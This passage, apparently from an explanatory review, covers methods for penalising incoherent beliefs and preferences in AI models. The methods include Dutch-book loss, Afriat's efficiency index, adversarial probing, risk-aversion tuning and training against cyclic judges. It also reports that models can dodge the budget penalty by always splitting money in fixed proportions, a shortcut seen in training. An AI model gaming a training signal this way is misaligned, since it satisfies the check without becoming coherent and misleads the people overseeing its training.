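One penalty is the sure loss from a Dutch book. Another is 1 minus Afriat's efficiency index, calculated from how the model spends a budget at various prices. Andrews prefers this index to the money pump index, which is awkward to use in training because it can jump when a purchase changes only slightly. Afriat's index can miss an inconsistency when there are exact ties, as in the three purchases described by Echenique and colleagues, but Andrews proves that such ties have probability zero when the prices are drawn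 at random.

The third penalty tests beliefs and preferences together. Suppose rain tickets cost $2, no-rain tickets cost $1, and every winning ticket pays the same. A model buys 3 rain tickets and 2 no-rain tickets. If the model values each extra dollar no more than the last, this purchase makes sense only if it thinks rain is at least twice as likely as no rain. Otherwise it would have bought fewer rain tickets.

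Later the prices are swapped, the model has more to spend, and it buys 10 rain tickets and 11 no-rain tickets. By the same reasoning, it must now assign no rain at least twice the probability of rain. No single set of beliefs fits both purchases. Yet the purchases contain no cycle, because the model couldn't have afforded the second bundle the first time.

The penalty depends on how far the larger number in such comparisons must shrink before the contradiction disappears. Here, shrinking the 11 tickets to 10 is enough, so the penalty is one eleventh, or about 0.09.

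Andrews suggests that a second model could look for questions that expose inconsistencies, as an adversary would. If rewording a question changes the answer, that would count too. But Andrews stresses that a coherent model may have terrible beliefs or goals, so the penalties can only supplement other training. A model can also easily avoid the budget penalty by always dividing the money in the same proportions. Dragonevskiy's first experiment showed that training can lead models to take shortcuts of this kind.

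Dragonevskiy points out that *Revealed Rationality* is a proposal and includes no training experiment of its own. But Andrews cites other experiments in which training made models more coherent. In one, rewarding accurate forecasts also made the forecasts more consistent with each other, though the training did not reward consistency.

Buchanan and Foster show that developers can also choose a model's preferences. They picked a level of risk aversion, trained an open model to have it, and found that its choices closely matched that level.

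For example, suppose a model ranks investments by their expected return minus λ times the variance, where a larger λ means more aversion to risk. One investment has an expected return of 5 per cent and a standard deviation of 10 per cent, and another has 12 per cent and 20 per cent. With λ at 2, the investments score 0.03 and 0.04, so the model chooses the riskier one. With λ at 3, they score 0.02 and 0, so it chooses the safer one. Both versions are coherent, so a developer cannot use a money pump to decide which to build and has to ask how much risk the client wants.

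Developers can sometimes leave the inconsistency alone. Many train a model by having another model judge its answers. The judge's preferences can be cyclic, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, so that no answer is best. A model that gives each of the three answers a third of the time will still do at least as well as any rival on average. *Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extended this idea to judges that use several criteria, each of which may produce cycles. Its method trained better models than the alternatives tried in the paper, without making the judge consistent.

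In all these cases, people decided which faults to fix and which to tolerate. None of the studies shows an agent losing money through a cycle and then changing its own preferences to prevent a repeat.

A direct test would resemble Chu and Chu's experiment, in which people went through a losing cycle of trades and then gave consistent answers about new bets. An AI agent would need a memory of its losses and some way to change itself, such as rewriting its own instructions or choosing examples for its next round of training. The experimenter could then offer it new options and see whether the cycles were gone. Some offers would need to come from people with no interest in exploiting the agent, because an agent that had only learned to refuse suspicious trades could otherwise pass with its preferences unchanged.
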